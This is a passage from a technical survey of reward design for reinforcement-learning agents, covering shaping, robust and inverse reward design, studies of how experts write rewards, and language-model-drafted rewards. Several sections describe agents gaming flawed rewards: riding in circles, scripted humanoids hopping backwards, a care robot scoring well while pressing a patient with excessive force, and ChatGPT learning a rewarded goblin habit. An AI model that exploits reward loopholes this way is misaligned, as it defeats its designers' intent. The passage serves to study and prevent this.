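Another agent couldn't tell two positions apart in a dark room. It kept entering and leaving on the same side because, according to its model, it would sometimes come out on the other. Sorg gave it a penalty for visiting places where its predictions had been wrong and a small bonus for trying new actions, and it then took the long way round. A fourth agent wasted time trying to walk past a fan that blew it backwards, and the same kind of reward worked for it too.

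| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Random agent | Designer's own reward | Fitted reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The reference agent for the hidden worm keeps track of where it has looked. In the other two rows, the reference agent is the best one that avoids the trouble spot. A single reward with rounded weights scored 89.6 in the dark room and 80.1 with the fan. This suggests that a designer who knows her agent's weakness may be able to reuse one reward in several environments, although these two were small and similar.

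### Specifying what to do or how to do it

Sutton and Barto, by contrast, advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Barto worked on both approaches. He and Sutton warned against rewarding a chess program for captures, but Sorg suggests that a reward for taking the opponent's queen might help if wins and losses are too rare for the program to learn from.

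A reward can specify what the agent should do or only what it should achieve. If the designer gives 0 for the action she prescribes in each state and −1 for any other, the agent will follow her prescription even if its model of the environment is wrong. If she rewards only the goal, the agent has to work out everything else. Sorg argues that the less limited the agent is, the better it can do with a reward for the goal alone. On this view, Sutton and Barto's advice suits capable agents, and the more limited the agent is, the further its designer departs from that advice.

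But departing from it is risky. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, giving it a small bonus for moving toward the goal. Because there was no matching penalty for moving away, the agent rode in circles.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to give such hints safely in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

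R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot can be in a room, in the hall or at the exit, where the task ends. From the room it can stay or go to the hall, and from the hall it can go back or leave. Leaving earns 1, every other action earns 0, and γ is 0.9. To encourage the robot to enter the hall, the designer could add 0.5 each time it does so, or she could use shaping with a potential of 0.5 for the hall and 0 for the other two states.

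| | Original reward | Simple bonus | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room to hall | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Hall to room | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Hall to exit | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Return for going straight to the exit | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Return for going back and forth for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the robot does best by never leaving the hall. With shaping, it loses on leaving the hall what it gained on entering, so going back and forth gains nothing. Most of the added terms cancel along any route, and after H steps they add up to γᴴΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term vanishes if the task goes on forever or ends in a state with potential 0. The second is the same for every policy, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

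Shaping helps the robot if it looks only one step ahead. Under the original reward, staying in the room and going to the hall both earn 0, but with shaping, going to the hall earns 0.45. A bad potential can instead trap the robot. If the hall's potential were −1, entering it would earn −0.9, and the short-sighted robot would stay in the room forever, while a far-sighted one would still leave. The guarantee covers agents that can find the best policy, which are also the agents that need the hint least.

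Devidze (2024) points out in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the most informative potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With those values, here 0.9 for the room and 1 for the hall, every correct move earns 0 and every wrong move earns a negative reward. But knowing these values means having already solved the task, so a designer who hasn't solved it has to rely on her knowledge of the field.

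How much shaping helps also depends on the learning algorithm. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that for Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to starting from different Q-values. The paper also proves that for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, shaping leaves the average update unchanged and may make the updates noisier.

The formula above shows that shaping, for an agent that plans H steps ahead, amounts to a bonus for the state in which the plan ends. This bonus can stand in for rewards beyond the agent's horizon, but it can't distinguish between two routes with the same start and end. Sorg expected this limitation to matter for planners that sample possible futures, because their errors can arise anywhere along a route.

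Sorg tested this on the board game Othello, with a planner that sampled 100 continuations before each move. Both kinds of reward used a weight for each of the 64 squares, but one kind was potential-based and the other was unrestricted. The unrestricted reward was no better when the planner looked 2 moves ahead. At 16 moves, the planner won more games with it than with any potential-based reward. At 32, the best rewards of the two kinds did about equally well, possibly because 100 samples were too few for such long plans. Giving up the guarantee therefore clearly helped in only one of the three settings, although unrestricted rewards also did better in a small maze with pits.

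### Predicting how a particular learner will respond

Once a designer gives up the guarantee, she has to know how her agent will behave under each reward. Another of Sorg's experiments shows how hard this is to guess. An agent spends a fixed number of steps in a 6 × 6 grid. It can eat worms on the spot, or carry a worm around some barriers and use it to catch a fish. The designer values each worm eaten at 0.04 and each fish at 1. The agent uses Q-learning, and it soon learns to eat worms but takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

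Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best rewards heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent would have had too little time left to benefit from learning to fish. From 26,000 steps, they rewarded eating fish and heavily penalised eating worms, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait on the way. For comparison, Sorg also tried the designer's own reward with the best constant added to every step. With that reward, fishing became the main behaviour only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps, and from there on the designer's total was about 450 lower.

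A designer who likes fish 25 times as much as worms would hardly think of punishing the agent for eating a fish. The right moment to switch to fishing also depends on the agent. An agent that explores more by acting at random eats its bait more often, so it needs a longer life for fishing to be worthwhile. A reward that suits today's agent may therefore hold back a better agent. For example, the reward suited to a life of 25,000 steps keeps the agent eating worms however long it lives.

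Sorg found these rewards by trial rather than predicting them. The search allowed 39 values for each of three levels of hunger, which makes 59,319 possible rewards for each lifetime. With this method, the designer needs less foresight, but she does need a simulator that contains both the agent and its environment. Sorg acknowledges that the thesis doesn't account for the computation used in the search, and that the agent might make better use of it. In the first worm experiment, for example, a designer with enough computation to let the agent plan 8 steps ahead would not need to fit a reward.

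A later algorithm by Sorg avoids the separate trials by adjusting the reward while the agent runs. It treats the numbers in the reward as parameters of the agent's policy and changes them in whatever direction raises the designer's return. The extra computation per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But the agent has to learn from its mistakes in the real environment, which may be acceptable when it is playing Othello but not when it is driving a car.

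### Allowing for ties and mistakes

A designer who can't predict the agent's response exactly can choose a reward that still works if her prediction is slightly wrong. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a designer who can add a limited amount to the reward an agent already has. One of their applications is computer security, where a defender places decoys in a network to mislead an attacker.

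In one example, an agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or one worth 2. The designer earns 1 if the agent passes through a certain square on the way to the smaller goal, and 0 otherwise. She can place up to 1 unit of reward on that square. If she places the full unit, both routes are worth 3 to the agent. The standard method assumes that the agent will break the tie in her favour, so it predicts a payoff of 1, but she gets 0 if the agent takes the other route.

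With a budget of 1.2, she could make her preferred route worth 3.2, and the tie would disappear. Wu and colleagues call such a solution an interior point because the agent's best response stays the same if the added rewards change slightly in any direction. They prove that an interior point gives the designer her full payoff however the agent breaks ties. She also gets it if the agent misperceives the added rewards, provided the errors add up to less than a certain margin, which is 0.2 here. An interior point exists whenever the designer could get her best payoff without spending her whole budget, assuming ties go her way.

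Their main bound for an agent that isn't fully rational concerns one that values randomness, like Pitis's softmax agent. Let τ be the weight it gives to randomness, which is 1/β in the earlier notation. The share of her payoff that the designer can lose is at most

2τ log n / (b(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of actions and b is the difference, for the agent, between its best return and the next-best return it could get without randomising. In words, she loses little if the agent is nearly rational and has a clear favourite, and the guarantee weakens as the agent's choices increase in number or its planning extends further into the future. With 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 1, she loses at most 3% at τ = 0.001 and 32% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.04 the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

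This reduces the designer's burden because she no longer has to predict the agent's response exactly. If she has budget to spare, she may also be able to increase b by making her preferred route more attractive. But she needs a complete model of the environment and a good estimate of the agent's own reward to calculate the solution, and a margin of 0.2 won't help her if she has overlooked a third goal.

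### Rewards that follow the learner

Devidze studies a teacher who changes the reward as the learner improves. The teacher knows a good target policy and can see the learner's current one. In each round, she looks for the reward that will do most to move the learner towards the target. In a simple version, a reward's usefulness in a given state is proportional to

Σ π(a)² × [A(a) − Ā] × [R(a) − R̄],

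where π(a) is the probability that the learner takes action a, A(a) is how much the action gains or loses compared with following the target policy, and Ā and R̄ are the learner's averages of A and R.

Suppose there are three actions with A equal to 0, −1 and −2, and the learner picks each a third of the time. The sum is (R₁ − R₃)/9, so the teacher should reward the first action and penalise the third. The reward for the second makes no difference. Once the learner stops picking the third action and picks the other two equally often, the sum becomes (R₁ − R₂)/8, and the teacher should penalise the second action instead.

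Devidze proved that the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions for a simplified learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In two simulated navigation tasks, learners reached good behaviour faster when the reward changed during training than when it was fixed. The advantage was greater for a group of learners that started with different bad habits. Devidze notes that changing the reward could also make learning unstable.

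With this method, the designer needs a good policy before she can write the reward. The target in the experiments was an optimal policy, and a designer who had one for her robot could usually just install it. The method makes more sense when she can't program the learner directly, as with the students in educational games that Devidze mentions.

### Letting a program tune the reward

Devidze also developed a method without a teacher, in which the agent adds two terms to its original reward. It learns one from experience, and the other is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Devidze analysed a chain of states in which the only reward is at the right-hand end. With 20 states on each side of the start, a simplified learner needs at least 524,288 steps on average to learn the best policy from the original reward. The learned term alone doesn't reduce this number, because the agent has nothing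 to learn from until it first reaches the end. With the bonus alone the learner needs 840 steps, and with both terms it needs at most 42.

In Gupta and colleagues' method, the designer supplies hints and a program sets how much weight they get. She writes a primary reward for the task itself and an auxiliary reward for what she thinks will help, such as getting closer to the goal. The agent learns from a weighted combination of the two, to which the program can add a term of its own. An outer loop evaluates the resulting policy by the primary reward alone and adjusts the combination. If the auxiliary reward makes the agent worse at the task, the program can set that reward's weight to 0.

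The program also chooses the agent's discount factor and penalises high values, so it favours rewards that let even a short-sighted agent learn to do well on the primary reward. Gupta and colleagues report that their method consistently led to good policies in tasks of various sizes, even with badly chosen hints.

Of the methods for fitting a reward, these two save the designer the most work. She doesn't need a solution to the task, as Devidze's teacher does, or a model of how the agent will respond. But Gupta and colleagues assume that the primary reward is correct, and they call a hint misspecified when it conflicts with that reward. Sorg likewise assumes that designers understand their own preferences. If the primary reward is wrong, a better search makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if the can-collecting robot's rescue penalty is too mild, a slow learner might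 never discover that risking a flat battery earns more reward, and that would be better for the designer.

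## Writing a reward with limited foresight, memory and time

A program can tune the agent's reward, but the designer has to write the primary reward herself, with limited memory, computing ability, foresight and time. These limits prevent her from finding some correct rewards. In experiments, even experienced designers often write incorrect rewards for a task on a 4 × 4 grid.

### Memory

A designer with limited memory may be unable to provide a reward that depends on the whole history, as Bowling and colleagues note. Suppose she wants an assistant never to tell the same user the same joke twice. To score a joke, she has to know every joke the user has already heard. If she remembers only the last ten, she can penalise only repeats of those, and an assistant that cycles through the same eleven jokes will never incur the penalty.

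More memory raises the limit without removing it. An overseer with ten bits of memory can be in at most 1,024 different memory states. With two kinds of step there are 2,048 histories of length eleven, so she has to treat at least two of them alike. This does no harm if both histories should receive the same rewards from then on. A designer with little memory therefore needs a goal for which a short summary of the past is enough. Counting cups is enough for the coffee goal, but the jokes require a record almost as long as the full list.

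### Computation

If the designer knows the environment exactly and can list the policies she finds acceptable, an algorithm by Abel and colleagues can find her a Markov reward, if one exists. It first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, then finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that there are none.

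With 10 states and 3 actions there are 59,049 deterministic policies, but the algorithm compares each acceptable policy only with the 20 that differ from it in a single state. Suppose a robot has to mop the left room and vacuum the right one. It must do better than a robot that mops both rooms, so vacuuming must earn more than mopping in the right room. It must also do better than a robot that vacuums both, so mopping must earn more than vacuuming in the left room. These two conditions ensure that it also does better than a robot that gets both rooms wrong, so the algorithm doesn't need to make that comparison.

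The general proof relies on the fact that one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its return. A path of such changes from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one, which has to be acceptable, includes a last unacceptable policy. That policy differs from an acceptable one in a single state, so the algorithm has already made sure that it is worse. The policies before it on the path are no better, so they are worse too.

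The running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the length of the designer's list. If she wants to rank all 59,049 policies, making the list will be the hardest step.

Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. Both acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go until a slip carried it forward. With the computed reward, Q-learning quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

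The algorithm must be able to use any number as a reward. If the designer allows only finitely many values, such as 0 for "bad" and 1 for "good", the problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward design problem. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds. Each clause requires that at least one of three variables be true, or that at least one of three be false. For each variable x, Abel and colleagues create two end states, "x is true" and "x is false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. The designer ranks this action above a guaranteed reward of 0 and below a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. For the clause "x, y or z is true",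 another action leads to the three "true" states with equal probability. The designer ranks this action above a guaranteed reward of 0, so at least one of the three states must have a reward of 1. Any reward that fits all the designer's rankings gives a solution to the puzzle.

If she could use values in between, she could give each of these states 0.5, which fits all the rankings without solving anything. So a designer who uses only "good" and "bad" to keep things simple may make a correct reward harder to find. But the result concerns the worst case. With 20 states, there are about a million ways to assign 0 and 1, and a computer can try them all.

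### Foresight

Both results assume a known environment. Abel and colleagues also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Their example amounts to a robot with two rooms and two buttons. The designer wants it to press green in the left room and red in the right room. In one building, green makes the robot stay and red makes it change rooms, so it should end up on the left, and a reward of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right room works. In another building the buttons are swapped, so the robot should end up on the right and the rewards have to be reversed. No fixed pair of room rewards therefore works in both buildings. The designer could reward button presses instead, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions.

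Rewards for outcomes can fail in the same way in more ordinary cases. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a courtyard or go round it, and crossing saves time worth 1. The designer wants the robot to cross when the ground is dry and go round when the ground is wet, and she has to choose a penalty for falling over.

| Courtyard | Chance of a fall, dry | Chance of a fall, wet | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
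| Cobbled | 1% | 10% | Between 10 and 100 |
| Paved | 0.05% | 0.5% | Between 200 and 2,000 |

If she has seen only the cobbles, she might choose 50. The robot will then cross the paving even when it's wet, because 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 is less than 1. She may accept this, since falls are rare there and "go round when it's wet" was only a rule of thumb. But she can decide this in advance only if she thinks of the paved courtyard.

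If the designer can list all the environments, Abel and colleagues' algorithm can combine the inequalities from each and look for one reward that works in all of them. Usually she can't list them all, and she may misjudge which ones deserve attention. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program chose the next environment for a simulated designer to examine. This led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where a flawed reward made the self-driving car crash.

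### How people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In this process, the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and adjusts the reward.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do this for an hour each. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.

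Participants chose an algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward by giving a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have written a correct reward from the start by giving 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added further hints.

The researchers counted a reward as valid if its best policy avoided hunger as well as the plain reward's best policy did. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid with food and water as far apart as possible, so 53% of the experts had failed to express the task. The corners changed at random with each training run, and participants tried only about four different rewards each, so a participant who happened to get easy layouts would have seen nothing wrong.

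One invalid reward gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The agent's best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks reasonable. It collects 0.3 on most steps by staying at the water. If it sets out for the food and becomes thirsty on the way, it loses 1 per step until it gets back.

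Booth and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in 83% of the sessions. Participants judged how good each condition was and wrote down a number, but the agent adds these numbers up over time. Only 30% said anything about how rewards accumulate. One participant who did pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition.

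The study covers one artificial task, and most designers have more than an hour. But few real tasks are as simple as this one, which had a known correct answer and only four numbers to choose.

### Overfitting a reward to one algorithm

A designer who works by trial and error also tailors the reward to the agent she tests. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it does better than some alternative with the algorithms and settings she tried, but worse than that alternative across the wider range she cares about.

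They tested 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty with Q-learning. One reward kept the agent free of hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. Another reward, tested with two deep-learning algorithms, kept the agent free of hunger for about 139,000 of a million steps with one algorithm and 15,000 with the other. The researchers also ranked all the rewards by performance in each setting and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations were 0.04 to 0.12 between different discount factors and learning rates, and −0.08 to 0.25 between algorithms. The discount factor partly defines the task, so some of the disagreement between discount factors would remain even with a perfect learner, but this doesn't explain the differences between algorithms.

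Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, Booth and colleagues judged that 15 had overfitted. They counted a participant if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by 2% of all training steps with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less convincing because anyone who tries enough rewards is likely to discard one that passes this test.

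Booth and colleagues, like Sorg, recommend using one reward to define the task and a separate one to help the current algorithm learn it. A designer who changes algorithms can then replace the second reward and still judge the new agent by the first.

### Eight checks for a written reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed checks that a designer can run on a reward regardless of the algorithm she plans to use. They applied these checks to 19 research papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors.

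| What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results | A bonus for staying in the centre of the lane |
| Trajectories that the reward and people rank differently | A crash that earns more than staying parked |
| More tolerance of risk than people accept | One crash every 55 km |
| Loopholes that trained agents find | Circling to collect a reward for progress |
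| Missing outcomes | Nothing for passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | A crash penalty and a repair bill that both cover damage to the car |
| Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | Adjusting weights after each training run |
| An incomplete description of the task | No stated discount factor |

A problem in the top four rows is a fault in the reward, and one in the bottom four is a warning.

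Knox and colleagues compared how reward functions rank two imagined cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the papers, and in seven of those the car that crashed earned more. The designers almost certainly did not want this, but they had rewarded progress and set the crash penalty too low to outweigh that reward.

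The check on risk uses the continuity axiom. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car covers more than 55 km per crash. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the crash penalty would have to be about a million.

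Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A designer might object that a huge penalty would teach the agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The temporary low penalty is a training aid, separate from the reward that defines the task. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these in detail, and none explained which part of its reward was the real goal.

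All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate training aid. They also accept it when watching the agent leads the designer to change her mind about what she wants, because the reward should then change too.

### Measuring agreement

Checking rankings pair by pair can also produce a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward ranks the same pairs by return. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, the score is

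(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y those tied only for the person. Without ties this is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the score. In a task that never ends, neither does potential-based shaping, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

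In their experiment, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of their choices without the score and 93% with it. But the "expert" ranking behind the score came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human error, and the researchers didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce it.

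*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with real human judgements, gave 11 practitioners a more demanding task: tuning eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the alignment score and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the control group had only five members, and its average and standard error would be the same if one member's reward had led to a landing every time and the other four never had. The score saved little work, as participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers therefore had a program fit the reward directly to the preferences.

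The number of comparisons a designer needs depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200, though a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Seno and colleagues, 2025) studied a realistic racing game and found that the score predicted preferences between trained agents comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. The paper's experiments collected ten per round for at most four rounds.

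*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the score where training agents would be impractical, and lists as an advantage that it covers how a reward ranks all the trajectories, not just those at the top. But scoring the whole ranking can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a reward ranks 20 trajectories correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.8, but an agent that maximises the reward will pick the worst trajectory.

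### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In Eureka, a model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, writes several reward functions as programs, and receives a report on the agents trained with them. It then revises the best function. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the best of eight functions produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

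This example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such systems under equal conditions. The paper also tests 30 refinements, some from earlier work and some new, of which only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent that scored highest during training. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights in a sum and seldom changed its structure.

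These systems save the designer's time, but someone still has to specify what counts as success. If a system uses a benchmark's own score, any fault in that score carries over. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of the trained agents and rated them. Their ratings of whether the agent had done the task agreed well with the benchmark on simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but less well for simulated robots that care for patients (0.36) and simulated humanoids (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted one humanoid to hop backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much reward.

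There were only two raters, and a designer may not care whether a robot walks gracefully, but she would care that one of the care robots scored well for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Other systems replace the benchmark score with a model that watches the agent. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also use such a model to evaluate their results. They report how often the agent succeeds and, separately, how closely its behaviour matches the instruction, based on the model's ratings of five videos per agent, each rated four times. But videos don't show force, however many times the model rates them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the model measurements such as speed when success depends on them.

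### Goblins in ChatGPT

Rewards for language models can go wrong in the same way, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about science, so it rewarded answers in that style during training. The reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, these answers tended to score higher than answers to the same problem that mentioned neither.

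The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became training examples for later models.

Users complained about an overfamiliar tone after the release of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company didn't trace the cause until after GPT-5.4. It then retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI added an instruction for that model's coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

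The harm was slight, and a single goblin may well be playful, so the designers had no reason to compare two equally playful answers that differed only in whether they contained a goblin. A comparison of that kind eventually exposed the fault.

### A worked check

Suppose the designer of the parcel robot has made up her mind about dents. She proposes a reward of 10 for a delivery, −1 for each minute of travel and −3 for a dented parcel. Before training anything, she writes down four trajectories and ranks them by hand. The table lists them in her order, from best to worst, with their returns under her first draft of the reward and three revisions.

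| Trajectory | First draft | Dent −9 | Minute −0.25 | Minute −0.1, dent −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact after 6 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Intact after 12 minutes | −2 | −2 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Dented after 4 minutes | 3 | −3 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Robot stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The first draft orders four of the six pairs as she does, so its score is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. It differs from her ranking on the other two because it gives the slow, intact delivery less reward than the dented parcel and less than staying parked.

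The time penalty is too high, since twelve minutes subtract more than the delivery adds. If she lowers it to 0.25 per minute and keeps the dent penalty at 3, all six pairs agree. She might first suspect that the dent penalty is too low, but raising it to 9 leaves the score at 0.33. The slow delivery then beats the dented one but still loses to staying parked, and the dented delivery now loses to staying parked too.

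She can then test the reward with a gamble. Suppose a rushed delivery takes 4 minutes and dents the parcel with probability q. With a charge of 0.25 per minute and a dent penalty of 3, it earns 9 − 3q on average, against 7 for the careful twelve-minute delivery, so the robot will rush unless q is above two thirds. If she would accept a risk of only 10%, the dent penalty has to be 80 times the charge per minute. At 0.25 per minute the penalty would be 20, and a dented delivery would again be worse than none. A charge of 0.1 and a penalty of 8 keep a dented delivery better than none and set the risk limit at 10%, because at that risk the rushed delivery earns 9.6 − 8 × 0.1 = 8.8 on average, the same as the careful one.

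She has made six comparisons and considered one gamble, all about trajectories she came up with herself. If the robot's sensor counts a parcel left on any desk as delivered, leaving it on the wrong desk after one minute earns 9.9, more than anything in her table.

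## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

None of the four trajectories that the parcel designer ranked ended at the wrong desk. She wrote down 10 for a delivery without deciding how good it is to leave a parcel at the wrong desk, but a robot that takes her reward literally will act as though she had.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent treat the written reward as an observation about the intended one. Singh and colleagues had asked which reward is best for a limited agent. In inverse reward design, the designer is limited, and the agent infers the reward she intended from the one she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to understanding language. Listeners usually take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said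 so. The agent likewise considers what the designer would have written if she had wanted something else.

### From the proxy to the intended reward

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment, the one she had in mind while writing it.

Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and w a candidate for the weights she intended. The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment under w̃, and records the average total of each feature as φ̃. If w were the intended reward, this behaviour would be worth w·φ̃. The likelihood of the proxy is then

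P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

This is the softmax rule again, with a designer choosing among proxies instead of an agent choosing among actions. A larger β means a more reliable designer, and at β = 0 her choice reveals nothing. The normalising term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × intended value) over all the proxies she could have written. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate after the agent has seen the proxy:

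P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The numbers in the proxy affect this result only through the behaviour they produce in training, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there provide the same evidence.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the intended reward as unknown and the proxy as an approximation to it. It assumes that, once the intended reward is fixed, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment the agent will face. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model includes the environment the designer considered, so the agent can judge where to trust the proxy.

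### Lava that the designer never saw

Suppose a robot's training environment had dirt, grass and a target but no lava. The intended value of a lava cell is either 0 or −10, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. The robot never crosses lava in training, whatever the proxy, so the value of lava affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). The proxy is therefore equally likely under both candidates, and each keeps its probability of 50%.

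The robot must then choose between a path over one lava cell, which earns 5 before counting the lava, and a detour, which earns 3. The proxy has no term for lava, so a literal agent crosses. For the inferring agent, crossing is worth 5 if lava is harmless and −5 if it isn't, which averages 0, so it takes the detour.

The 50% came from whoever built the agent, since the proxy provided no evidence about lava. If the initial probability of −10 had been below 20%, the agent would have crossed.

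Now suppose the training environment had offered the same choice between lava and a detour. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the designer could have written only two proxies, one that makes the robot cross the lava and one that makes it take the detour.

| Training environment | β | Probability that lava is worth −10 | Expected value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | Any | 50% | 0 | Detour |
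| Lava, robot took the detour | 1 | 89% | −3.9 | Detour |
| Lava, robot crossed | 1 | 0.04% | 5.0 | Cross |
| Lava, robot took the detour | 0.1 | 61% | −1.1 | Detour |
| Lava, robot crossed | 0.1 | 36% | 1.4 | Detour |

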